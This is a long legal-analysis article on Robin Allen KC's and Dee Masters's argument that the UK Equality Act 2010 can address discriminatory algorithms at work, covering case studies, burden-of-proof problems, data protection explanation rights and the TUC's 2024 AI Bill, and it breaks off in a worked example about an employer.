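# Robin Allen KC on algorithmic discrimination: existing equality law and the reforms he proposes

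## Robin Allen's work on AI and his reading of indirect discrimination

Robin Allen KC is a British barrister who specialises in employment and discrimination law. Since 2018 he has argued, mostly in joint work with the barrister Dee Masters, that the Equality Act 2010 already applies to decisions that organisations make with algorithms. The Act prohibits discrimination in Great Britain in work, services and public functions. An algorithm is a set of instructions for a computer, and machine-learning software derives some of those instructions from a large set of past examples, called training data. If the people behind those examples favoured men or white applicants, the software can favour them too. Allen and Masters think the Act can deal with this in principle, but that the people who lose out rarely know enough about the system to bring a claim. They have drafted legislation to change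 that.

### Career and main texts

Allen joined the Bar in 1974 and became Queen's Counsel (now King's Counsel), the profession's senior rank, in 1995. He was head of Cloisters, a London barristers' chambers, from 2002 to 2018. According to Cloisters' *Robin Allen KC*, he has acted in more than 40 cases in the Supreme Court and its predecessor, the House of Lords. One was *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2012), the first indirect age discrimination case to reach that level. He also advised the European Commission on its first two main equality directives. The Discrimination Law Association, whose members mostly approach the subject from the claimant's side, made him its honorary president after his predecessor, Sir Geoffrey Bindman, died in November 2025.

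He and Masters set up the AI Law Consultancy in 2018, and they co-wrote most of his work on AI. That year Allen and Masters warned employers and service providers in *Algorithms, Apps & Artificial Intelligence* that they could be liable for discriminatory software, even if they had bought it from someone else. In June 2020 they reported to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, on how such bodies could help regulate AI. Around the same time, they were teaching UK regulators a course on how AI can discriminate, according to University College Oxford's *AI and Equality Law* (2021).

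Allen and Masters gave their fullest treatment of British law in February 2021 in *Technology Managing People* (the 2021 report), which advised the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, on how far existing law could control AI at work. They later drafted the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill of 2024, a model law that puts the TUC's policy into statutory form. A March 2024 article for discrimination lawyers, announced in Cloisters' *Update on AI in the workplace*, urged the UK to replace its light-touch approach with something closer to the EU's. That November, in *Judges, Lawyers, and Litigation*, Allen and Masters (2024) asked employment barristers to think harder about whether judges and lawyers should use AI themselves. Allen has continued to speak on the subject. The Discrimination Law Association's *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026)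 lists a panel on AI and discrimination law in March 2025 and a talk that November on the Council of Europe's AI convention, which requires respect for equality throughout the "lifecycle" of an AI system.

### The steps of an Equality Act claim

Allen and Masters set out the Act as a series of steps. A claimant first identifies one of nine protected characteristics: sex, race, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, or marriage and civil partnership. The claimant must then identify prohibited conduct, which Allen and Masters expect in AI cases to be direct discrimination, indirect discrimination, harassment or, for disabled people, a failure to make reasonable adjustments. The conduct must also be unlawful in the setting where it took place, because the Act applies its prohibitions to particular activities, such as recruiting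 staff or serving the public. Exemptions and defences are considered last.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. An employer generally cannot justify it, except for age. Allen and Masters gave an example in their 2018 article. A chain of British gyms used members' titles to decide which changing room their cards would open. The software coded "Doctor" as male, so Louise Selby, a paediatrician, could not get into the women's changing room. The gym had not meant to discriminate, but lack of intent is not a defence to a claim of direct discrimination.

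Indirect discrimination concerns rules that look neutral. A requirement to work full time applies to everybody, yet it shuts out more women than men because women more often have the main responsibility for children. Section 19 of the Act breaks such a claim into four parts:

1. The employer applies the same rule, or would apply it, to people who do not share the claimant's characteristic.
2. The rule puts people who do share it at a particular disadvantage compared with everyone else.
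3. The rule puts the claimant at that disadvantage too.
4. The employer cannot show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

The statutory term for the rule is "provision, criterion or practice", or PCP. Both the term and the structure of the test come from EU equality directives. For the fourth part of the test, which lawyers call justification, the employer must name a legitimate aim and show that the rule can achieve it and is proportionate. Allen and Masters stress that a rule will almost never be proportionate if a less discriminatory measure would have achieved the same aim.

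In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants challenged a promotion test that ethnic minority and older candidates failed more often than others. Nobody knew the reason, and the Supreme Court held that a claimant does not have to explain why a rule has its effect. That helps a person who challenges a machine-learning system, since its designers may be unable to say why it ranks people as it does.

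### The algorithm as a provision, criterion or practice

The 2021 report's central claim is that an algorithm is itself a PCP. Allen and Masters reason that an algorithm is a rules-based process, and section 19 covers such processes. They add that the courts would probably treat the training data as a PCP too.

The argument that an algorithm can be a "provision, criterion or practice" is hard to fault, because British courts read the phrase broadly. The Court of Appeal set a limit in *Ishola v Transport for London* (2020), holding that a one-off decision about one person is not a "practice" unless it indicates how the employer would treat others in the same position. Software that puts every applicant through the same scoring process meets that test more easily than most human managers' decisions would.

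Training data is harder to treat as a PCP than the algorithm is. Section 19 requires that the employer *apply* the PCP to the claimant, and an employer who buys recruitment software applies the software. The supplier used the data, perhaps years earlier, and the employer may never have seen it. It is also unclear what a claimant would gain by challenging the data separately if the algorithm already counts as a PCP and she need not explain its effects. The data would still matter as evidence of how the disadvantage arose and whether a fairer version of the system was possible.

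Allen and Masters nonetheless see data as a perennial problem. They give the example of COMPAS, software that some American judges consulted in sentencing. In 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, analysed 7,000 of its risk scores and found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. The software's developer replied that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. Mathematicians later showed that an imperfect predictor cannot in general equalise both measures when the two groups' recorded reoffending rates differ. Section 19 does not specify a measure, so in a case like this the parties could argue at length over whether there was a "particular disadvantage" at all.

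In 2021, as Allen and Masters acknowledged, no case confirmed that an algorithm or its training data could be a PCP. They relied instead on the equality regulator's statutory code of practice. In November 2024 Allen and Masters searched the two main series of employment law reports for "artificial intelligence" and found nothing, although they knew of some first-instance tribunal cases, which do not bind other tribunals. (That search would miss a judgment that spoke only of an "algorithm".)

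The Court of Appeal has considered a related question in a different kind of claim. Yara Ali-Adib of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the regulator, discussed *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020) at the Discrimination Law Association's March 2025 conference. In that case, the court held that the police had failed to consider whether live facial recognition might discriminate indirectly by race or sex. The judges evidently thought software could do so, but they were applying public bodies' duty to think about equality in advance and did not decide a section 19 claim.

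### A job advert that fewer women saw

Case Study A in the 2021 report applies the argument to a company that pays a global social media platform to advertise a job in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). The advert's wording favours neither sex. The platform's algorithms adapt to users' behaviour to get each advert the most attention, and men see this one 20% more often than women do. Younger women are even less likely to see it.

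Allen and Masters treat the algorithm as one PCP and the data behind it as another. The platform applies both PCPs to men and women alike. Women are at a particular disadvantage because they are less likely to see the advert. If the platform has equal numbers of each sex, about 100 women see it for every 120 men. An individual woman meets the third part of the test if she would have applied for the job but never saw the advert. As justification, the platform and the company might plead that they wanted to reach as many suitable candidates as possible. Allen and Masters think this would probably fail, because the company could have used a specialist STEM publication or website, which anyone can read.

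They do not take the last step of asking whether the discrimination in the example would be unlawful. To establish that, a claimant would have to bring it within the Act's provisions on recruitment if she sued the company, or on services if she sued the platform.

The facts in the case study come from Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker's *Algorithmic Bias?* (2018), which examined how Facebook delivered a STEM careers advert across 191 countries. Lambrecht and Tucker attributed the gap between men's and women's views to price. Advertisers compete for women's attention, especially younger women's, so an advert costs more to show to a woman. An algorithm that gets the most views from a budget therefore shows the advert to more men. The case study instead assumes that the algorithm picked up a preference for men from users' behaviour, but women who saw the advert were if anything more likely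 than men to click on it.

If price is the cause, the training data is no longer the relevant PCP. A better candidate would be the practice of showing each advert to whichever users cost least to reach, or the company's decision to buy advertising on those terms. Either one applies to everybody and leaves women worse off, so the first three parts of section 19 are still met.

Justification becomes more open to dispute. The company would now argue that it was trying to reach the most people for its money. British courts do not accept saving money as a sufficient aim on its own, but in *Heskett v Secretary of State for Justice* (2020) the Court of Appeal accepted that an organisation's need to live within its means could be a legitimate aim. A small employer with a fixed recruitment budget could make that argument, but it would probably be weaker coming from the platform, which runs the auction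 and profits from it.

The specialist publication is a doubtful answer in any case. Section 19 concerns who in fact loses out, and although anyone may read an engineering magazine, its readers may well be mostly men. If three in four were, the advert would reach three men for every woman, a much wider gap than the platform's 1.2 to one. Allen and Masters could fairly reply that the right comparison is among people qualified for the job, and that women engineers may read the magazine as often as their male colleagues do. But that reply creates a difficulty for their own claim, because the 20% figure describes Facebook users at large and does not show how many qualified women missed the advert. A more convincing alternative would be to stay on the platform and pay for equal exposure, though an advertiser who buys views by sex has to satisfy the Act's rules on positive action.

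### The Deliveroo ruling

In late 2020, the Labour Court in Bologna, Italy, applied closely related law to the software that determined which of Deliveroo's food delivery riders got first access to work, and found indirect discrimination (*Filcams CGIL Bologna and others v Deliveroo Italia*). As Allen and Masters describe it, the system scored riders on reliability and flexibility and sorted them into three priority groups. It took no account of why a rider had cancelled late or been unable to work at the busiest times.

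Allen and Masters read the system as discriminating on several grounds, including sex, since women more often have to drop work at short notice to care for someone. The unions that brought the case were mainly concerned with strikes. A rider who went on strike lost priority just like a rider who failed to turn up, and the court treated union activity as a form of protected belief. Union membership is not a protected characteristic under the Equality Act, so a British claimant would need to base the argument on sex or disability. Since January 2024, a man might also be able to use the argument based on sex, under section 19A of the Act. A father who cancelled shifts to look after a child could rely on the disadvantage to women if he suffered substantively the same disadvantage.

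Italian discrimination law implements the same EU directives as section 19, so the ruling is good support for the view that a scoring algorithm is a PCP. It is much weaker support for the view that training data is a PCP. Ginès i Fabrellas (2025), in *Equality, AI, Algorithms and Automated Decisions*, classifies Deliveroo as a case of bias from the choice of variables, and uses Amazon's recruitment tool as the example of bias from the data set. The Bologna court considered a fairly conventional points system, and a British tribunal faced with a machine-learning model would have to go further than that court did.

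### Direct discrimination and the limits of the Act

In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth object to the habit of treating algorithmic bias mainly as indirect discrimination. The distinction matters because an employer can try to justify indirect discrimination but generally cannot justify direct discrimination. They argue that some systems discriminate directly even though nobody programmed them to use sex or race.

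The argument draws on older case law about criteria that only look neutral. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council gave free swimming to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, whatever the council's motives, because the pension age itself depended on sex. Machine learning can produce similar criteria. Amazon's experimental recruitment tool reportedly marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" and CVs from graduates of two women's colleges.

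Allen and Masters are closer to this position than the emphasis of the 2021 report suggests. They had already treated the gym's changing-room software as direct discrimination. In the same 2018 article, they considered software that rates CVs by how closely they resemble those of successful existing staff, and thought a rejected applicant might have an indirect claim "or even perhaps a direct claim".

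In a footnote to Case Study A, Allen and Masters suggest that the STEM advert might also support a direct discrimination claim. They rely on *R (Coll) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017), which concerned hostels for people leaving prison. There were so few hostels for women that women ran a greater risk than men of having to live far from home. The Supreme Court held that this was direct discrimination, even though some women were placed near home. Women on the platform likewise run a greater risk than men of missing the advert.

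The analogy weakens if Lambrecht and Tucker are right about price. The prison authorities assigned people to hostels by sex, whereas the platform was distributing the advert according to cost. A court would have to decide whether cost was a proxy for sex. It might be if rival advertisers were paying more specifically to reach women. On the current facts, a claim of indirect discrimination looks safer for the advert, and a direct claim looks safer for the gym.

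Tanya Krupiy, a legal scholar at Newcastle University, has a more basic doubt about the Act. According to the abstract of her May 2025 talk at the Cambridge Faculty of Law (2025), the harm that AI causes is difficult to map onto existing legal concepts, which makes the harm hard to see and the Act hard to invoke. Case Study A may be an example, because younger women were the least likely to see the advert and their disadvantage came from age and sex in combination. The Act mostly deals with characteristics one at a time. Section 14 covers combined direct discrimination, but the government announced in 2011 that it would not bring the section into force. A young woman can claim as a woman or as a young person, but either comparison may understate what happened to her.

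Allen and Masters concluded more hopefully from the same example that an Act written before anyone foresaw the problem "can be moulded to meet the modern context". They worry that women who never saw the advert cannot find out that they missed it. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has since taken a view that partly supports each side. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it called the law that may apply to AI "patchy and confused". It also heard that people are often unaware that an AI system is affecting them, which is closer to Allen and Masters's complaint than to Krupiy's.

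## Proving discrimination by a system that cannot be inspected

Allen and Masters's first conclusion about existing law in the 2021 report is that the Equality Act can in principle deal with discriminatory AI but "can only be used effectively where transparency is guaranteed". To win, a claimant has to prove how a system treated her and people like her. The employer or its supplier holds that information, and the Act gives her no way to get it before she sues. She may therefore lose a good claim or never bring it.

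Until its repeal in April 2014, section 138 of the Equality Act 2010 let a person who suspected discrimination send the employer a set of questions, and a tribunal could hold silence or evasive answers against the employer. People can still ask questions without the statutory procedure, and a tribunal may still take a refusal to answer into account.

"Guaranteed" is probably too strong, because a claimant needs enough information to make out a case, and that can be much less than a full account of the system. The Bologna court ruled against Deliveroo even though the company never explained exactly how its software calculated riders' scores. The unions knew the rule that mattered, which was that missed shifts lowered a rider's priority.

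### What a claimant may not know

Some people, like the women who never saw the STEM advert in Case Study A, do not know that a system has affected them. The TUC's surveys in 2020 found that workers and union representatives often suspected their employer of using AI but could not tell whether it was. For example, a lecturer might know that the university monitors students through a teaching platform but not whether it monitors lecturers too.

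Others know about the software but not how it reaches its results, which Allen and Masters call the "black box" problem. UK Human Rights Blog's *Rise of the algorithms* (2019) lists several possible causes. A company may hide the workings to protect its intellectual property, the system may be too technical for non-experts, or it may be so complex that even experts cannot follow it. A court order can overcome secrecy, and an expert witness can help with technical material. If even the designers cannot explain the system, they have no explanation to disclose. But after *Essop*, an indirect discrimination claimant does not need one, and figures showing how the system scored men and women would usually help her more than the code would.

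Allen and Masters also worry that trade agreements will protect secrecy. The UK's 2020 agreement with Japan prevents either country from demanding a company's source code as a condition of selling software there. But the same clause lets courts and regulators require the code for an investigation or legal proceedings. The clause therefore seems a bigger obstacle to a law requiring suppliers to disclose their code in advance than to a claimant who has already sued.

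Finally, a claimant may not know who introduced the bias. One company may write the algorithm, another supply the training data and a third sell the finished product to the employer. Allen and Masters call these organisations the "value chain", and their second conclusion is that its length makes the right to equal treatment harder to enforce. This matters less in a claim against the employer, who is responsible for the rules it applies to applicants whether or not it wrote them. But it makes evidence much harder to obtain, because an employment tribunal can order people outside the case to disclose documents only if they are in Great Britain, and many software suppliers are not.

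### The video interview

In Case Study B of the 2021 report, a disabled man applies for a fixed-term data entry job. A recruitment company interviews him through an online platform. Its software analyses his words and facial movements, then gives the employer feedback to use in its hiring decision. He scores badly and suspects that the reason is his disability, which affects his face and voice.

Allen and Masters based the example on HireVue, an American company that sells video-interview software. Researchers at the AI Now Institute in New York had reported criticism that its method "massively discriminates" against people whose disabilities affect their expression or speech, such as some stroke survivors. In January 2021, shortly before Allen and Masters' report came out, HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing faces, but it continued to analyse speech.

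The applicant's best claim is that the employer failed to make a reasonable adjustment. Under section 20 of the Act, an employer must take reasonable steps if a provision, criterion or practice (PCP) puts a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage compared with people who are not disabled. "Substantial" means only more than minor or trivial. Under section 20, the applicant does not have to prove that disabled people generally do worse, as he would under section 19. Allen and Masters treat the algorithm as the PCP and suggest that an interview with a trained human would be a reasonable step.

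He still has to prove the disadvantage. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held in *Project Management Institute v Latif* (2007) that a claimant must do so, and point to an adjustment that might have helped, before the employer has to answer. A low score alone is weak evidence, because many applicants who are not disabled also score badly.

The employer may also be able to plead ignorance, a difficulty that Allen and Masters do not discuss in the case study. The duty does not apply if the employer did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that the applicant was disabled and likely to be at a disadvantage. An applicant who understands how the interview works and asks for a human interviewer beforehand is in a much better position than one who raises his disability after being rejected.

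### Section 136 and the burden of proof

Discrimination is hard to prove even when a human makes the decision, so section 136 of the Equality Act 2010 divides the task into two stages. First, the claimant must prove facts from which the tribunal could decide, "in the absence of any other explanation", that the employer broke the law. If she does, the burden of proof shifts to the employer, and she wins unless it shows that it did not break the law.

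The official notes to the Equality Act 2010 describe a man of Chinese ethnic origin who applies for promotion and is not interviewed, although less experienced and less qualified white colleagues are. Once he has enough evidence of less favourable treatment because of his ethnic origin, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. He can make that comparison because he knows his colleagues. An applicant rejected by software usually does not know who else applied or how they scored.

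In *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Efobi* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that a claimant must show, at the first stage, that the facts he relies on are more likely than not to be true. Mr Efobi, a postman born in Nigeria with qualifications in computing, had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 managerial or technical jobs at Royal Mail. The Court rejected his argument that the wording of section 136 had removed any burden on claimants at the first stage. At that stage, a tribunal must consider all the evidence, whichever side produced it, except the employer's explanation for the treatment.

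The second part of the judgment is more worrying for someone challenging an algorithm. Royal Mail did not call any of the people who had rejected Mr Efobi, and relied instead on two managers who could describe its recruitment process in general terms. The Court held that the tribunal did not have to hold this against Royal Mail. An employer might likewise call a manager who knows roughly what its recruitment software does, but nobody who knows how it scored the claimant. A tribunal could still hold that against the employer, but *Efobi* does not require it to. An academic case note, *Efobi v Royal Mail Group*, suggests that the result might have been different if the judges had asked how the burden of proof ought to work in discrimination cases.

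### Using the lack of transparency as evidence

Allen and Masters think secrecy can help the claimant. They rely on *Danfoss* (1989), a European Court of Justice decision about a Danish employer that added individual supplements to its workers' basic pay. Nobody outside management could tell how it calculated them. Figures for 157 workers showed that men earned 6.85% more than women on average. The Court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate.

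That would help a claimant facing an algorithm that nobody will explain, but the women in *Danfoss* also had pay figures. Because the pay system was secret, they did not have to identify which part of it caused the gap, but they still had to show that there was a gap. The applicant in Case Study B has no such figures, only his own score.

*Meister* (2012) sets a further limit. A German company twice rejected Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, without an interview, although her qualifications matched the job. She asked whether it had hired someone else, and on what basis. The European Court held that EU law gave her no right to this information, but that a national court could treat a complete refusal to disclose any information as one factor pointing towards discrimination.

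Under these cases and *Efobi*, secrecy can support a claim, but the claimant needs other evidence as well. The applicant in Case Study B could combine the employer's silence with expert evidence that similar software misreads people with his condition, and that might be enough. Allen and Masters accept that suing in the hope of such an inference is risky and will put many people off.

In 2021 they described *Danfoss* as still part of UK law after Brexit, which remains broadly right. Legislation in 2023 ended the supremacy of EU law but kept older EU judgments as "assimilated case law". Tribunals generally still follow these judgments, but the Court of Appeal and Supreme Court may depart from them.

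### The 2019 opinion on government systems

Allen and Masters had already applied this reasoning to two government systems in a legal opinion commissioned in 2019 by the Legal Education Foundation, a charity that funds work on access to justice. They summarised the opinion for local authority lawyers in *Government automated-decision making*.

The EU Settlement Scheme allowed European nationals to secure the right to stay in the UK after Brexit. A person who had lived in the country continuously for five years could get "settled status". The Home Office checked length of residence automatically against tax and benefit records, but left out Child Benefit and Child Tax Credit. Most people who receive Child Benefit are women, so Allen and Masters thought the software might be more likely to miss women's years of residence. They concluded that the scheme "could very well lead to indirect sex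 discrimination". The Home Office had a legitimate aim in deciding applications quickly, but it had given no convincing reason for leaving out relevant data.

This part of the opinion depends very little on the black box problem, because Allen and Masters knew which records the Home Office had omitted. They lacked figures showing whether women did worse. Applicants could send other proof of residence if the automatic check failed, so the likely disadvantage was the trouble of finding documents, or the risk of accepting a lesser status without realising that more evidence would help.

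The other system was risk-based verification, which some councils used to look for fraud in claims for housing benefit and help with council tax. Software gave each applicant a risk rating, which determined how closely the council checked the claim. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, also record that councils used algorithms to evaluate these claims. Allen and Masters found no public information on how the software worked. Most of the councils' equality assessments they saw were "very superficial", and some published data showed that such schemes rated high numbers of women as more likely to commit fraud.

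They argued that if an applicant had "some evidence" of discrimination and the system was completely opaque, the council should have to prove it was not discriminating. This follows *Danfoss* closely and is more careful than the 2021 report's suggestion that a tribunal might infer discrimination from the lack of transparency itself. They also doubted that councils could justify the system, because there was evidence it was not very good at finding fraud.

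Central government has since become somewhat more open. According to Counsel, the barristers' magazine, all government departments must now follow a standard for reporting their use of algorithms, but the full extent of the benefits department's digital tools is still not public.

### The right to an explanation

A person who cannot get information under the Equality Act may try data protection law instead. The UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, lets people ask for a copy of their personal data and basic facts about its use. Allen and Masters found this inadequate because the applicant in Case Study B needs to know how the software turned his data into a score.

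The regulation requires "meaningful information about the logic involved", but in 2021 this applied only to decisions under Article 22, which covered those with legal or similarly significant effects that a computer made without human involvement. In Case Study B, the employer could reply that the software only gave feedback and that a manager made the decision. Allen and Masters thought the duty also did not apply if the automated decision was necessary for a contract. This is doubtful, because the contract exception permits the decision but does not obviously remove the duty to explain it.

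Even where the duty applied, a general description could satisfy it. In an example from European guidance, a lender that refused a loan because of a credit score could list the main kinds of information it had considered, such as previous arrears, and add that it regularly tested its methods for bias. Allen and Masters had criticised similar British guidance in their evidence to the Committee on Standards in Public Life, published in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards Written Evidence*, and asked for explanations that went beyond a "generic description". A disabled job applicant given an account like the lender's would not learn whether he had been rejected because of his facial movements.

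Two later rulings of the EU's Court of Justice address much of this complaint. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German bank refused a woman a loan after a credit agency gave her a poor score. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, the video-interview company in Case Study B could not avoid Article 22 just because the employer made the final decision.

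In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome might be. If the company claimed trade secrets, a court or regulator would have to weigh them against her rights. Such an explanation is very close to what Allen and Masters wanted, and it could give the applicant in Case Study B the evidence he lacks.

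Both rulings came after Brexit, so British courts may consider them but do not have to follow them. British law has meanwhile changed separately. In 2021 the government consulted on reforming data protection in *Data: A New Direction*. In a second opinion for The Legal Education Foundation, Allen and Masters warned that the proposals confused "outcome fairness" with non-discrimination, which was "simply wrong in law". An organisation could meet a general standard of fair outcomes and still fail the specific tests in the Equality Act. They feared that organisations would break the Act while believing they were complying. *Reform UK Data Protection Law may lead to discrimination* lists six changes they sought, including an express ban on discriminatory data processing, a duty to check for discrimination and publish the results, and personalised explanations.

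A narrower reform followed under the next government. *UK Data Reform*, by Drake and Goold, dates its start to October 2024, when ministers introduced the Data (Use and Access) Bill in the Lords. The resulting Act of 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules, in force since February 2026. They cover significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", so an employer can no longer avoid them by having a manager approve whatever the software recommends. But they let organisations automate more decisions than before, with tighter limits only where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must give people information about the decision and let them contest it before a human. The Act does not expressly require that information to be specific to the person, and it does not expressly ban discriminatory processing.

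### Public bodies and the Uber Eats claim

In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the facial recognition case, the Court of Appeal also explained how public bodies' duty to consider equality in advance applies to software they cannot inspect. In *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights*, Ali-Adib (2025) concludes from the judgment that a public body cannot pass the duty to its supplier or rely on the supplier's broad assurances, and that a manufacturer's refusal to release information is no excuse. Ali-Adib adds that the duty is just as strict when the body is only trying out the technology.

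*Bridges* would have been a strong argument against councils that had assessed their fraud software only superficially. But the duty concerns the process a public body follows, and the Court did not find that the facial recognition software was biased. The duty also does not help the applicant in Case Study B if his prospective employer is an ordinary private company.

Pa Edrissa Manjang's claim against Uber Eats could have tested how a tribunal would approach an opaque system in the private sector. Manjang, a Black courier, lost access to the company's app after its facial recognition checks failed to match his photographs. He claimed race discrimination, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission helped fund the case. Uber Eats settled in 2024, paying him without admitting liability, so the tribunal never decided whether his evidence was enough to shift the burden of proof.

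Allen and Masters predicted in 2019 that equality claims about AI would be "the next battle ground over the coming decades". In March 2025, Ali-Adib still described British cases involving AI as rare. She attributed this partly to the black box problem and partly to the cost of litigation. Claimants may need a data scientist to analyse the system, their opponents are often multinational companies that can afford to prolong a case, and an employment tribunal does not usually order the losing side to pay the winner's costs.

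## The changes to the law that Allen and Masters drafted

Allen and Masters ended the 2021 report with 17 recommendations for legislators, regulators and unions. The boldest on discrimination would completely reverse the burden of proof for high-risk uses of AI at work. The employer would have to prove from the outset that it had not discriminated, so the claimant would skip the first stage of section 136.

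They also wanted claimants to be able to take any organisation in the value chain to an employment tribunal. An organisation would have a defence if it could show that it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the discrimination. Employers already have this defence when one of their staff discriminates, and Allen and Masters think it has improved workplace culture since 1975. They expected it to have a similar effect on companies that develop software.

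Two more proposals concerned data protection. Allen and Masters wanted the Data Protection Act 2018 to state that discriminatory data processing is always unlawful. They would have used the Equality Act's definition of discrimination, so the rule would not have covered indirect effects that an employer can justify. They also wanted compulsory equality audits. Employers already had to assess the impact of high-risk data processing, but the TUC's working group on AI had told Allen and Masters that these assessments did not routinely cover discrimination.

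### From recommendations to a Bill

In 2021 Allen and Masters advised the TUC not to make a new AI Act its main aim. Parliament had little time for major legislation, and British employment law had usually developed through amendments to existing Acts. In September 2023 the TUC nonetheless set up a taskforce to produce a new Act and commissioned Allen and Masters to draft it.

According to the TUC's *The AI Bill project*, an advisory committee met three times and commented on successive drafts. Kate Bell of the TUC and Gina Neff of Cambridge University chaired it. The members included MPs from several parties, trade unions, the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, the technology industry body techUK, and the CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff. The policy is the TUC's, so the members' advice does not amount to an endorsement. An earlier Private Member's Bill by the MP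 Mick Whitley, which he based on the TUC's own manifesto, also inspired the project.

The TUC published its *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* in April 2024. It has 52 clauses, and the drafters' explanatory notes apply many of them to imaginary employers. Some of the 2021 proposals changed considerably before they reached the Bill.

| Proposal in 2021 | What the 2024 Bill contains |
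|---|---|
| Discriminatory data processing is always unlawful | No equivalent clause |
| The employer must disprove discrimination in high-risk cases | Clause 29 reverses the burden of proof but adds a new defence |
| Claimants can sue anyone in the value chain who did not take all reasonable steps | Clause 26 covers employers and their agents, but no clause creates a claim against suppliers |
| Equality audits are compulsory | Clause 14 makes risk assessments compulsory, while audits are voluntary but necessary for the new defence |
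| Regulators publish joint guidance on avoiding discrimination | Under clause 42, the Equality and Human Rights Commission publishes guidance every two years |

### High-risk decisions and what workers could find out

Under clause 6, a decision is high-risk if it could have legal or similarly significant effects on a worker or jobseeker. Schedule 2 lists decisions that count as high-risk unless the employer proves otherwise, including those on recruitment, pay, working hours, discipline and dismissal. The wording of clause 6 resembles Article 22 of the UK GDPR, but the Bill also covers decisions that software only "supported", such as the one in Case Study B.

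The definition of high-risk decisions is broad enough to include a supermarket's use of AI to set shifts according to footfall and the weather, even if the system uses no data about staff. It does not cover a factory's use of AI to decide how many bottles to make, unless this affects someone's shifts.

Clause 14 requires an employer to carry out a risk assessment before it makes high-risk decisions with AI, and at least every 12 months afterwards. The assessment must describe the system's purpose, logic, data and value chain, and the risks to workers' rights. Later assessments must also examine how the decisions have affected people with different protected characteristics. In one example from the notes, a warehouse uses AI to flag unsafe behaviour. After a year, a manager checks 10% of the alerts against CCTV footage and looks at whether false alarms are more common for particular racial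 groups or for one sex.

A claimant could use figures like these to show a particular disadvantage. But clause 15 requires the employer to share its assessments only with its own workers. A rejected applicant would have to rely on the employer's register of AI systems, which clause 16 opens to jobseekers. She could learn from it which systems the employer used, for what purpose and with what type of data, but not how women had scored.

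Clause 17 also lets her ask how a high-risk decision affected her personally, and gives the employer 28 days to explain in writing. Clause 18 lets her ask for a human with the power to change the decision to reconsider it. In 2021 Allen and Masters thought employers should not use high-risk systems that could not provide meaningful explanations. The Bill is more lenient, because an employer need not explain a decision if doing so is not "reasonably practicable". The notes apply that exception to a man who never saw an advert for a nursing job, because the software had chosen its audience from more than a million people. The exception would probably also apply to the women in Case Study A.

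Clause 25 would help them more. It would prohibit employers from discriminating when identifying jobseekers or advertising to them, so a woman could claim against the company in Case Study A without having applied for the job. In the notes' example, a recruitment agency's software predicts that only women will be interested in nursing vacancies, and a male jobseeker can sue the agency or the employer. He would still have to find out that he had missed the advert.

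### The new burden of proof

Clause 29 would add three subsections to section 136 of the Equality Act. The new section 136(3A) would apply when someone alleges that an employer discriminated at work as a result of relying on an AI system. The tribunal would have to find against the employer unless the employer proved that neither it nor the system had discriminated. The claimant would not need other applicants' scores and would no longer have to pass the first stage, at which Mr Efobi failed.

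In 2021 Allen and Masters limited the reversal to high-risk uses. The new subsection omits that limit, but this probably makes little difference because, according to the notes, any decision about workers or jobseekers is high-risk if the employer makes it with a tool that could discriminate.

If the employer cannot disprove discrimination, it still has a defence under section 136(3B) if it meets three conditions:

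1. It did not create or modify the system.
2. It audited the system for discrimination at each stage of the value chain before using it for high-risk decisions.
3. It had safeguards designed to remove the risk of discrimination after the audit, including monitored steps to stop its staff from using the system in a discriminatory way.

Under section 136(3C), other organisations in the value chain can still be liable under parts of the Equality Act that do not concern work, even if the employer succeeds. Clause 40 requires the tribunal, when judging the audit, to consider whether the employer followed the Equality and Human Rights Commission's guidance and approved technical standards, and whether an approved body had certified the system.

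The drafters explain in the notes that the black box "should not disadvantage claimants". They also recognise that an employer that bought its software may be unable to see how it works, a problem Allen and Masters raised in 2021. The defence is meant to reward such an employer for checking the software before using it.

Clause 26 treats any decision by an AI system that an employer deploys as the employer's own. Employees can be personally liable for discrimination under the current Act, but under clause 27 an employee who relied "to any extent" on the system would not be liable, because the drafters think the employer is better placed to reduce the risk.

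The phrase "to any extent" is so wide that a prejudiced manager could escape personal liability by giving some weight to the software's recommendation. The notes include an example meant to limit this, in which a manager receives an automated alert about a conversation between a black employee and a white employee and disciplines only the black employee. According to the notes, he is liable because the decision was "his alone". But he acted on the alert, so he could argue that he had relied on the system to some extent. The employer in the example successfully uses the audit defence, so if the manager's argument also succeeded, the black employee would lose against both.

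### Employer N and Employer B

Employer N buys an AI system that assigns its staff to project teams. N audits the system before using it, then lets it run without human review but assesses every year how it affects people with different protected characteristics. A woman complains that the system frequently puts her on inferior projects because of her sex. N cannot explain how or why this happens, so it cannot disprove discrimination, but according to the notes its defence still succeeds.

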